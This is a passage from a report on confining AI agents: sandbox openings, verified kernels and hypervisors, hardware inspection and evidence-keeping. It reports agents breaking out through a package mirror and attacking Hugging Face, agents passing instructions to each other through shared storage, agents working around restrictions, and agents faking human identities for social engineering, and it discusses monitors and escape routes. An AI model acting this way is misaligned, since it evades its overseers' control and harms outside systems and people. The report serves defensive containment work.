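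If an owner points a one-way link inwards, a computer outside can use it to send the sandbox a fixed collection of software packages every night. No secret can leave through that link, whatever the agent does. But the agent can't request a package, because a request is an outgoing message, so the owner has to guess what it will need. The link would also deliver a package with an attacker's instructions hidden in it as reliably as a harmless one.

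Now suppose the link only carries finished code and logs out to a reviewer's computer. Nobody can use it to send the agent new instructions, and that restriction would have stopped the attackers in the previous section from updating their malware. But the agent can send anything over the link, including a secret or a program that does damage when the reviewer runs it.

Two one-way links in opposite directions form a two-way connection. If a program outside automatically answers every outgoing request with the package it names, the pair works much like a less convenient network cable. If a person instead reviews the requests once a week and decides which to grant, an attack becomes much slower and more likely to be noticed, but what gets through then depends on that person's decisions.

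Hardware can also limit volume. A transmitter whose circuits are limited to 1,000 bits a second can send at most about 11 megabytes a day. Like any rate limit, this protects a large model's weights far better than it protects an encryption key.

| Opening | Direction | Volume | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | The hardware fixes it | The transmitter's speed limits it | No guarantee |
| Package mirror on a network | Both ways, because the agent has to ask for packages | Software or the speed of the cable limits it | Depends on the software that checks requests and packages |
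| Commands from a model outside | Both ways | Software or the speed of the cable limits it | No guarantee |
| Drives that staff carry | Both ways, if the same drive goes back in | The size of the drive and the number of trips limit it | Depends on the checks at each trip |
| A person who reads the results | Outwards, and inwards if the person replies | The person's reading speed limits it | No guarantee |

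### Secrets that never enter the sandbox

The one guarantee an owner can make about content is that an agent can't send out information it has never had and can't work out. Anthropic applies this to credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether because of a user, an attacker or a model finding an unexpected route.

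An agent may still need to use a service that requires a key. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a commercial product announced in February 2026, lets an agent do this without holding the key. Programs inside the sandbox get only a meaningless placeholder. When one of them sends a request to an approved address, a proxy (a program that relays requests) outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. The key's safety therefore depends on the proxy.

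The agent can also misuse a service it is allowed to reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, treats as separate problems controlling which resources an agent can reach and controlling what it may do there. It gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent used a connection it was supposed to have.

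A list of approved addresses has a similar weakness. Willison notes that one of the risks Anthropic had missed was that data could leave through its own file service. An owner who approves an address approves everything the service there can do, including storing files for other people.

### The package mirror at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents' only permitted connection was to a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first statement.

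The mirror was an obstacle by this report's definitions. This program accepted requests from the agents and could fetch things from outside, so it kept them off the internet only as long as it had no flaw they could find. OpenAI had put it there partly as a precaution, because without it the sandboxes would have had to contact public servers directly. In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that it wanted to give agents a usable computer, with a browser and the ability to install packages. Some tasks needed neither internet nor tools, but others needed limited access to one or both.

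OpenAI then announced many changes. High-risk or untrusted code must now run in virtual machines. Two separate sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster of computers, so that a fault in only one set should not let an agent out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. The mirror was one of these services.

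The rules on access are also stricter. Research computers may connect only to a tightly controlled set of destinations, and technical controls should prevent a sandbox from changing its own network limits. High-risk work gets no internet connection, either directly or through another machine. If a high-risk task needs web content, it can use only a service that holds stored copies. Other research may use the same service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case permission. This distinction is sensible because fetching a live page sends a request to an outside computer, and that request can carry information, while a stored page can be supplied without anyone outside noticing.

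OpenAI is adding sensors on the machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools for stopping an evaluation quickly. It is also extending the automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

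OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an alert isn't always enough. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the same kind of evaluation. The staff on call investigated and decided they did not need to stop it.

All of these measures are still obstacles, since they depend on software and on people responding. Several independent obstacles are much better than one, and OpenAI doesn't claim more than this. The company says that even if an agent took over an entire cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward". In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot. This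 shows that the problem had not gone away, though it was not a fair test of the finished design, because OpenAI had described many of its changes as work in progress.

### Should tests run on a separate network?

In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach reports that some security experts think ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills, and that air-gapped test environments, which are physically separated from other networks, may be essential. Alspach also quotes an executive of WWT, a technology company with a centre where customers can test advanced AI models. WWT would presumably gain from more demand for such centres, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

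The main drawback of an air gap is that it makes the test less realistic. Programmers constantly install packages, most of which depend on others, but in an air-gapped environment every package has to be there before the test begins. If one is missing, the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. In a test of hacking skill, this error is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. The testers could copy a whole public collection of packages, but the copy would take up a lot of space and gradually go out of date. An inward one-way link could keep it current.

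Closing a connection can also unintentionally make a task impossible. OpenAI found that some of its training tasks relied on files that the agents had no permitted way to reach, and that an agent given one of these tasks tried to get around the restriction. Anyone who moves tests to an isolated network should therefore check that each task can still be done there.

Isolation also slows people down. In July, OpenAI said that even the temporary controls it introduced after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity". Isolation seems worth the delay for a test of hacking ability, because the testers can put the target computers on the isolated network too, so that a successful attack hits only those. Isolation makes less sense for an agent whose usual job is to look things up on the web.

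### Can an owner stop an agent from learning about the outside?

In a 2022 post, *Side-channels*, David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, accepted that a running computer always leaks some information to its surroundings. But he argued that an owner can prevent a program from learning anything about the outside beyond what its inputs reveal.

The argument rests on determinism. A program is deterministic if the same inputs always produce exactly the same steps and the same result. Suppose it receives inputs x and computes a function f(x). Everything in its memory at every moment follows from f and x. If it is raining outside and the rain doesn't affect x, the program goes through the same steps as it would on a dry day, so it can't find out about the rain however intelligent it is. In the notation of information theory,

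I(W; M | X) = 0

W is the state of the outside world, M is the contents of the program's memory, and X is the inputs. The formula means that someone who already knows the inputs can learn nothing more about the world from the memory.

Ordinary programs don't satisfy this, because they can read a clock, receive network messages or get random numbers from the computer, and all of these can differ between two runs with the same inputs. Davidad would therefore remove these and every other source of variation, and use error-correcting memory.

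Davidad had in mind an AI built for a single task, whose developers wanted to keep it from learning about subjects such as human psychology or virology. They would also have to choose its training data carefully. His test is whether the data would be just as likely in an alternate universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Data from a program playing Go against itself passes, and data from simulated collisions between randomly shaped objects might, but text collected from the web fails.

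#### Objections to the argument

One reader of the post pointed out that even deterministic code can reveal something about the computer it runs on. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. If a machine splits a long sum evenly across eight processor cores, the last digits of the total may reveal the split. Davidad replied that most of these conventions are natural enough that computers anywhere might share them. The reader answered that each small design choice still reveals a few bits of information, and the two did not settle how much those bits would help.

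Another reader mentioned Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a confined program read data from outside its confines. Davidad answered that such attacks need a way to measure time, which his sandbox wouldn't provide. The reader thought someone might still find a substitute for a clock in the behaviour of faulty hardware. This is the more serious objection, because the formula assumes that the machine computes f correctly, which real machines sometimes fail to do.

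Random memory errors are a smaller worry. Davidad cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At that rate, the expected number of faults in the whole training run is between 0.0002 and 0.06, so there would probably be none. Any fault would be close to random and would give the program almost no information.

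Graphics processors make determinism harder. A large model spreads its calculations over many processors at once. They don't always finish in the same order, and a different order can change the rounding. To get identical results every time, the software has to make some processors wait for others. One reader thought this would probably rule out determinism for modern AI. Davidad thought determinism was "eminently doable" with no noticeable loss of speed compared with the best current practice. He pointed out that blockchain programs already have to run identically on every computer in their network. But those programs are far smaller than a language model, and nobody in the discussion had tried to make a language model deterministic.

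For agents, the condition on inputs is a bigger problem than the hardware. A coding agent's model has learned from human writing, and its task files are full of names, dates and comments. It learns more from each package, web page or user reply. An owner can't hide the human world from such an agent, but might hide particular facts about a session, such as today's date or what else the machine is doing. To do that, the owner would have to fix all the inputs in advance, withhold the clock, and make the model's word choices repeatable, since they are usually partly random. This might be feasible for a short test on prepared files, but hardly for an agent that works with people all day.

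### People who read the output

Davidad also pointed out that a program's output can have effects through the people who read it, and that these effects are hard to avoid or even to notice. A one-way link can guarantee that nothing returns along the fibre, but it can't stop a reviewer from running a program, changing a setting or plugging in a cable because the agent's report recommended it.

Conversations with AI models can shift people's opinions on public questions. Getting a trained operator to break a rule is different, but it would be unwise to assume that operators are immune to persuasion.

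Agents have also tried to deceive people without anyone asking them to. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes an incident during security testing at the UK AI Security Institute where agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). Those agents had reached people outside. An agent with no network connection can influence only the people who read its output, but they are probably among the few who can change the sandbox.

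Owners can reduce this risk by limiting what the reader sees and can do. If the task is to repair a program, an automatic test can check whether the repair works, so nobody has to read the agent's arguments for it. A reviewer who has no authority over the sandbox can't be talked into opening it. If somebody must have that authority, Guillotine's rule that five of seven administrators must agree before they relax the isolation would at least force the agent to persuade several people. People can break these rules, so they are obstacles rather than guarantees.

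### Green and the optimists

In September 2026, Green was mainly concerned about openings that several agents share. Although their sandboxes were isolated from each other, agents at OpenAI had found that they could leave instructions for one another in the package store they all used, and these instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks what would happen if the agents were personal assistants exchanging e-mails and shared documents. He concludes that they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. This worm would consist of instructions that take over an agent and get it to pass them on. Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will spread such instructions, although nobody has yet seen a case outside the laboratory.

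In a test environment, a fairly simple remedy is to give each sandbox its own copy of the packages, with nowhere to leave a message for the others. But people use personal assistants to read and send messages, and the worm Green describes would spread through connections that every sandbox was set up to allow.

He had raised a related objection in late 2025, in a Hacker News forum discussion of Willison's *Living Dangerously with Claude*, an article on running coding agents in sandboxes. Writing as matthewdgreen, he asked what a sandbox achieves if an attacker has taken over the agent and the agent's owner later runs its code, largely unreviewed, with network access. Another reader called this tangential because the article was about letting agents work without constant requests for permission. That describes the article fairly but doesn't answer the objection. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox.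 The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research in which an agent never left its sandbox, but a trusted program outside later ran a file the agent had written.

Others doubt that the sandbox itself will contain the agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that a virtual machine won't work. He quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded that an ordinary virtual machine has too many features that a modern agent with hacking skills could attack.

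The security researcher Thomas Ptacek was less impressed by the agents at OpenAI. Willison quotes his view that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done much the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, the incident is weaker evidence of a recent advance in AI, but most networks were already vulnerable to agents like these.

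Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that controls on agents can keep pace with the agents' abilities if companies and governments invest enough. The claim about the incident is convincing, because much of what OpenAI announced afterwards, such as a second layer of network controls, is ordinary security practice. It applies less to Green's worm, which could spread without any sandbox failing.

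Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the problem of controlling agents is solved, and they expect it to get harder as agents improve. They also concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

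## How can anyone check that a removal holds?

If a script meant to delete the wireless driver from the example computer finishes without an error, the owner knows that the script ran, but not that the computer can no longer use the card. A second copy of the driver may remain in another folder, or somebody may have run the script on the wrong machine.

NIST's July 2025 draft on erasing storage separates verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the erasing step finished successfully. Staff look at the tool's completion status and any errors, or inspect the pieces if they destroyed the drive. Validation means deciding whether the data is effectively gone. If it isn't, staff have to repeat the job with another technique or move to a stronger method.

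A step can pass verification and still fail validation. The draft's example is a shredder that works normally but cuts a disc into pieces 50% larger than the organisation accepts. Degaussing or overwriting a flash drive can fail the same way, for the reasons given earlier.

Under the draft, staff also don't have to examine a drive's contents after clearing or purging it, unless their organisation requires this. That is reasonable for an office disposing of thousands of ordinary drives. But one drive in the 2011 flash experiment reported success with all its data intact, so it would have passed a check of its completion status. For data that matters, somebody should have tested that model of drive properly at least once.

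### What a failed attempt shows

One way to check a removal is to ask someone to undo it. If they succeed, the removal has failed. If they don't, how much that shows depends on their skill, their tools and how long they tried, which is why Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation relative to a given level of effort.

The same applies when the tester is an AI agent. If an agent spends a day trying to restore the network connection and gives up, that is evidence about that model, with those instructions and that budget. A model released six months later may succeed. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that two outside testers had seen models go beyond the intended boundaries because of how test settings and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

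Failed attempts to get around a removal are better evidence that it holds if the tester has more help than the agent will have, such as administrator rights and the design documents. Even then, it is better to examine the removal directly where possible. Anyone who opens a computer's case can see that a slot is empty, although recognising a second wireless chip on the main board takes some knowledge. Software limits can't be checked by looking inside the case.

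### What a virtual machine separates

A virtual machine has its own kernel, memory and simulated devices. The processor checks each memory access against tables that the hypervisor controls, so a program in one virtual machine normally cannot request data from another.

But all the virtual machines on a computer use the same physical processor. *Isolation and Beyond* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the parts that virtual machines share, including caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) and circuits that predict what a program will do next. These parts make programs run faster, and what one program leaves in them can change the speed of another.

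The barrier can therefore fail if a flaw in the hypervisor lets an agent take control of the real computer, or if information leaks through the shared hardware even though the hypervisor works perfectly. Schneier reported a test, published in August 2026, in which an AI agent got out of ordinary virtual machines. Owners can reduce the amount of code that might contain a hypervisor flaw by leaving out simulated devices the agent doesn't need, such as a display.

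Hardware protections can fail too. In 2018, two related families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, showed that software could bypass the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel. According to Hunt and colleagues, this had been true of every widely used processor family for decades. Before 2018, the lack of any known bypass had looked like good evidence that the separation worked.

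Hunt and colleagues conclude that software should treat hardware isolation as fallible and add protection of its own. For example, two isolated programs could exchange a message of exactly 8 kilobytes every 5 milliseconds, adding padding when there is little or nothing to send. An observer would learn nothing from the messages' size or timing. This would constantly use 1.6 megabytes a second. On the link between an agent and its supervisor, it would stop the agent from signalling through the timing of its messages, but the agent could still signal through their contents.

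### The seL4 proofs

Testing can't rule out a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor, because nobody can try every possible sequence of inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. The best-known example of a system with such a proof is seL4, the small kernel mentioned in the first section.

The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote a precise specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the code never does anything else. A computer program checks every step of the proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the proof covers the kernel's C code in every verified configuration. In some configurations, a further proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

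Other proofs, also for particular configurations, show that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information.

To illustrate the last of these, imagine two runs of the computer that start identical except for a secret that one program holds. If a second program observes the same things in both runs, it learns nothing about the secret. The proof establishes that any second program, even one written by a very capable agent, will observe the same things, as long as information can travel only by routes that the proof's model includes.

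A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so it can miss a leak that the specification allows. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should produce random numbers, but whose specification requires only that it return some whole number. A version that returned another program's secret would meet that specification. The seL4 developers avoided this problem by leaving no such freedom in the parts of the specification that a program can observe.

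The seL4 Foundation says that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the first proof in 2009. It says that people have found defects in configurations without a proof and in every kind of code that the proof assumes is correct. This is the Foundation's own account, but it also quotes independent researchers who used six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no errors that produced wrong code.

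#### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The main ones for a sandbox are:

- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved. Disks and network cards commonly work this way, so their drivers need verification too.
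- The processor has no routes for information other than those in the model. The Foundation says this is known to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

The owner also has to configure the system correctly. If the configuration lets two programs write to each other's memory, the proof that they can't interfere with each other's data no longer applies.

With a list like this, a reviewer can check a few specific things instead of thousands of lines of code. But the Foundation accepts that a proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world. A faulty chip or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory can break a verified kernel.

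The proofs have become more relevant to sandboxes. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft had proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the security proofs for these processors now include the virtual processors that guest operating systems run on. However, Heiser (2026) notes that seL4's verification still applies only when the kernel uses a single processor core. Most current computers have several, so an owner who wants the proof to apply has to give up much of the machine's speed.

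### Closing the timing leaks

If one program fills a cache with its own data, the next program on the same core reads some of its memory more slowly. Two cooperating programs can use this delay to send a message.

Ge and colleagues proposed a set of measures against this, called time protection. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs so that no two use the same part. It wipes the smaller memories inside the core each time it switches programs. How long wiping takes depends on what the last program did, so the kernel always waits as long as the slowest wipe could take.

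On the common Intel-type and Arm processors tested, the available instructions could not wipe all of the state inside the core. A group led by Wistoff later added an instruction to an open-source processor to clear this state. Buckley and colleagues report that it closed every known timing channel of this kind on that processor. The instruction needed 0.4% more circuitry and took no longer than clearing the core's main data cache.

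Buckley and colleagues then tried to prove that time protection works. Because manufacturers do not specify the exact order in which a processor reads and writes memory, the team listed all the memory that the kernel might touch on a program's behalf and reasoned about every possible order of access within that list. They proved that nothing leaks if the kernel touches only the listed memory and the processor meets certain written requirements. In 2023 they had not finished connecting this result to the existing seL4 proofs. They also assumed a single core and programs that never communicate, and they did not consider leaks through heat, power use or radio signals.

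The work was still going on in 2026. Sison (2026) says in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the work relies entirely on the new requirements for the hardware. His September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection* (2026), describes ways for programs on seL4 to send messages in one direction without creating a timing channel in the other, but he and his colleagues had not yet verified them.

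An owner who can't wait for this can run the sandbox on a dedicated computer. The agent then shares no caches with other programs, but it can still vary how long its visible work takes.

### Verified isolation in the cloud

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering virtual machines with a proof of this kind in 2026. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the company's hypervisor that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component, so AWS could concentrate on verifying it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the servers using it are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

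*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. The proofs show that one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from other virtual machines and that operations on those machines don't change it. They cover creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet the handling of some attached devices.

The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the language AWS used, are correct. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs. Without that access, customers can't tell whether the property AWS proved is the one they need.

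*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for AMD's encrypted virtual machines. AMD designed the encryption mainly to protect a virtual machine from its host. A sandbox usually needs to protect the host from the virtual machine, so the result is more useful for protecting a supervisor like the one in *Airlock* than for confining an agent. The proofs are also about a formal model, and the actual chips may differ from it.

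### Measuring a shield and inspecting hardware

All of these proofs assume correct hardware. Someone has to check the hardware, and the metal around a shielded room, by other means.

MIRI suggests that an inspector check an enclosure by switching on a radio noise source inside it and measuring what leaks out. This is much better than listening for signals from the computer itself, which might not be sending any during the test. Because the source's strength is known, the inspector can measure how much the enclosure blocks, and the result applies to any signal at the same frequency and place.

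The equipment still limits what the inspector can conclude. If the source is 80 dB stronger than the weakest signal the receiver can detect, and the receiver detects nothing outside, then the enclosure weakens signals by at least 80 dB. To show that it weakens them by at least 100 dB, the inspector would need a stronger source or a more sensitive receiver.

The simplest way to inspect the computer is to open it and compare its parts with the list of what should be there. MIRI expects this to reveal undeclared standard parts, such as an extra hard drive. To find something hidden inside a component, inspectors can X-ray it and compare the image with one from a unit they know to be good, as companies already do to detect counterfeit electronics. The comparison fails if the manufacturer altered every unit, including the reference, because the images will match. An X-ray also doesn't reveal what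 firmware a chip contains, so the owner still needs signatures for that.

The most thorough method is to take a device apart completely, which usually destroys it. MIRI suggests concentrating on parts that are cheap to replace but would make good hiding places. It is unsure whether a complete teardown favors the inspector or the person hiding something. It expects that a teardown by a capable agency would deter many attempts, but this is only an intuition.

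For most sandbox owners, a wireless chip that nobody knew was there is a more likely problem than an opponent who hides transmitters in servers. Opening the case and reading the manufacturer's parts list may be enough to find such a chip.

### How many devices to inspect

An owner who destroys each device to inspect it can check only a sample. If a share p of the devices is altered and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

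P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the devices are altered, each random pick misses them with probability 1 − p, so n picks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 5% are altered and an inspection never overlooks an alteration. The chance that 59 inspections all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, so the chance of finding at least one altered device is just over 95%.

| Share of devices altered | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
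|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula is exact only for a very large stock of devices. In a batch of 100 with 5 altered, 45 inspections are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, because each good device the inspector sets aside raises the share of altered ones among the rest.

Inspections that miss alterations are a bigger problem. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of recognising an altered device, p in the formula falls from 5% to 2.5%. The 59 inspections then have a 78% chance of finding an altered device, and the inspector needs 119 to get back to 95%. The inspector also has to choose devices at random, because a supplier who knows which ones the inspector will open can put the altered parts in the others.

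Sampling works better for MIRI's treaty inspectors, who need to catch a cheater only once, than for an owner with one secret to protect. If one machine in 1,000 is altered, 59 inspections have about a 6% chance of finding it. The altered machine may be the one running the agent, so the owner would do better to inspect the machine that runs the agent.

A design fault is much easier to find by sampling, because every unit has it. If a model of drive has a faulty erase command, taking apart one drive can reveal it, provided the fault shows up every time. Two of the drives in the flash experiment erased properly only after a reset, so it would be wise to test a few units in different conditions.

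### When a check expires

A check applies only to the system as it was at the time of the check. A technician may later replace the main board with one that has a wireless chip, or an electrician may run a new cable through a shielded wall and weaken shielding that had tested perfectly. An update to the hypervisor can introduce a flaw that earlier tests could not have found.

Replacing a part with a newer version of the same product can also change the owner's protections. Hunt and colleagues warn that a limit built into the hardware of one graphics processor may be implemented in software in the next version, where programs may be able to bypass it. Manufacturers value the freedom to make such changes, so they may not announce them.

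Proofs also go out of date. AWS has to maintain its proofs as it adds features, because a proof about last year's code is little evidence about a function written this year. Heiser describes how researchers worked out the longest time that any seL4 operation could take on an older Arm processor, but could not keep the analysis up to date after Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. They have recently redone it for open-source processors.

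A check can go out of date even if the system stays the same, because people may discover a flaw that was already there. When Spectre became public, for example, any earlier assessment of the processors then in use was out of date. An owner should therefore repeat a check after any relevant change, after news of a relevant flaw, and from time to time regardless. NIST asks organisations to test their erasing equipment periodically, even if they haven't noticed a fault.

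Surprise inspections make it harder for someone to prepare the site for the inspector. MIRI suggests using clear resin with reflective particles to embed parts that should never change. The particles settle in a random pattern that the inspector records, and anyone who opened a part would have to reproduce that pattern to avoid detection.

### What evidence to keep

NIST's draft describes a certificate for each sanitised drive. It records the drive's make, model and serial number, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and how staff verified the result. It also identifies who did the checking, when and where. If researchers later find that version 3 of an erasing tool is faulty, the owner can use the certificates to look up which drives it handled.

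The draft also points out that certificates show that staff sanitised particular drives, but not that they sanitised every drive. To show that, the owner needs to record each drive when it arrives and track it until it leaves. Network connections have the same problem, since even a careful record of three removed cables is of little use if there were four.

The table suggests what to keep for some of the removals discussed so far.

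| Removal | Evidence that the step ran | Evidence that it holds | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless card taken out | Entry in the maintenance log | Photographs of the open case, and a list of every radio on the main board | After a repair or a new part |
| Driver deleted | Output of the script | Record of who tried to get the card working, with what access and for how long | When a more capable model or new privileges become available |
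| Drive sanitised | Completion report | Results of reading the chips of test drives with the same model and firmware | When the model or firmware changes |
| Agent confined to a virtual machine | Saved configuration | A proof that covers that configuration, or else a record of tests | After an update or a newly published flaw |
| Room shielded | Builder's certificate | Attenuation at each frequency, measured in the finished room | After building work or wear to the door |

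When a test finds no way out, the record should include the tester's qualifications (or the exact model, if the tester was an AI), the access and tools they had, and the hours they spent. The result is almost useless without these details. The record should also list what nobody tested, such as frequencies below 1 kilohertz, so that a later reader doesn't assume the result covers them.

The owner should keep all of this on a machine that the agent can't reach, because an agent with administrator rights could rewrite any log in its sandbox.
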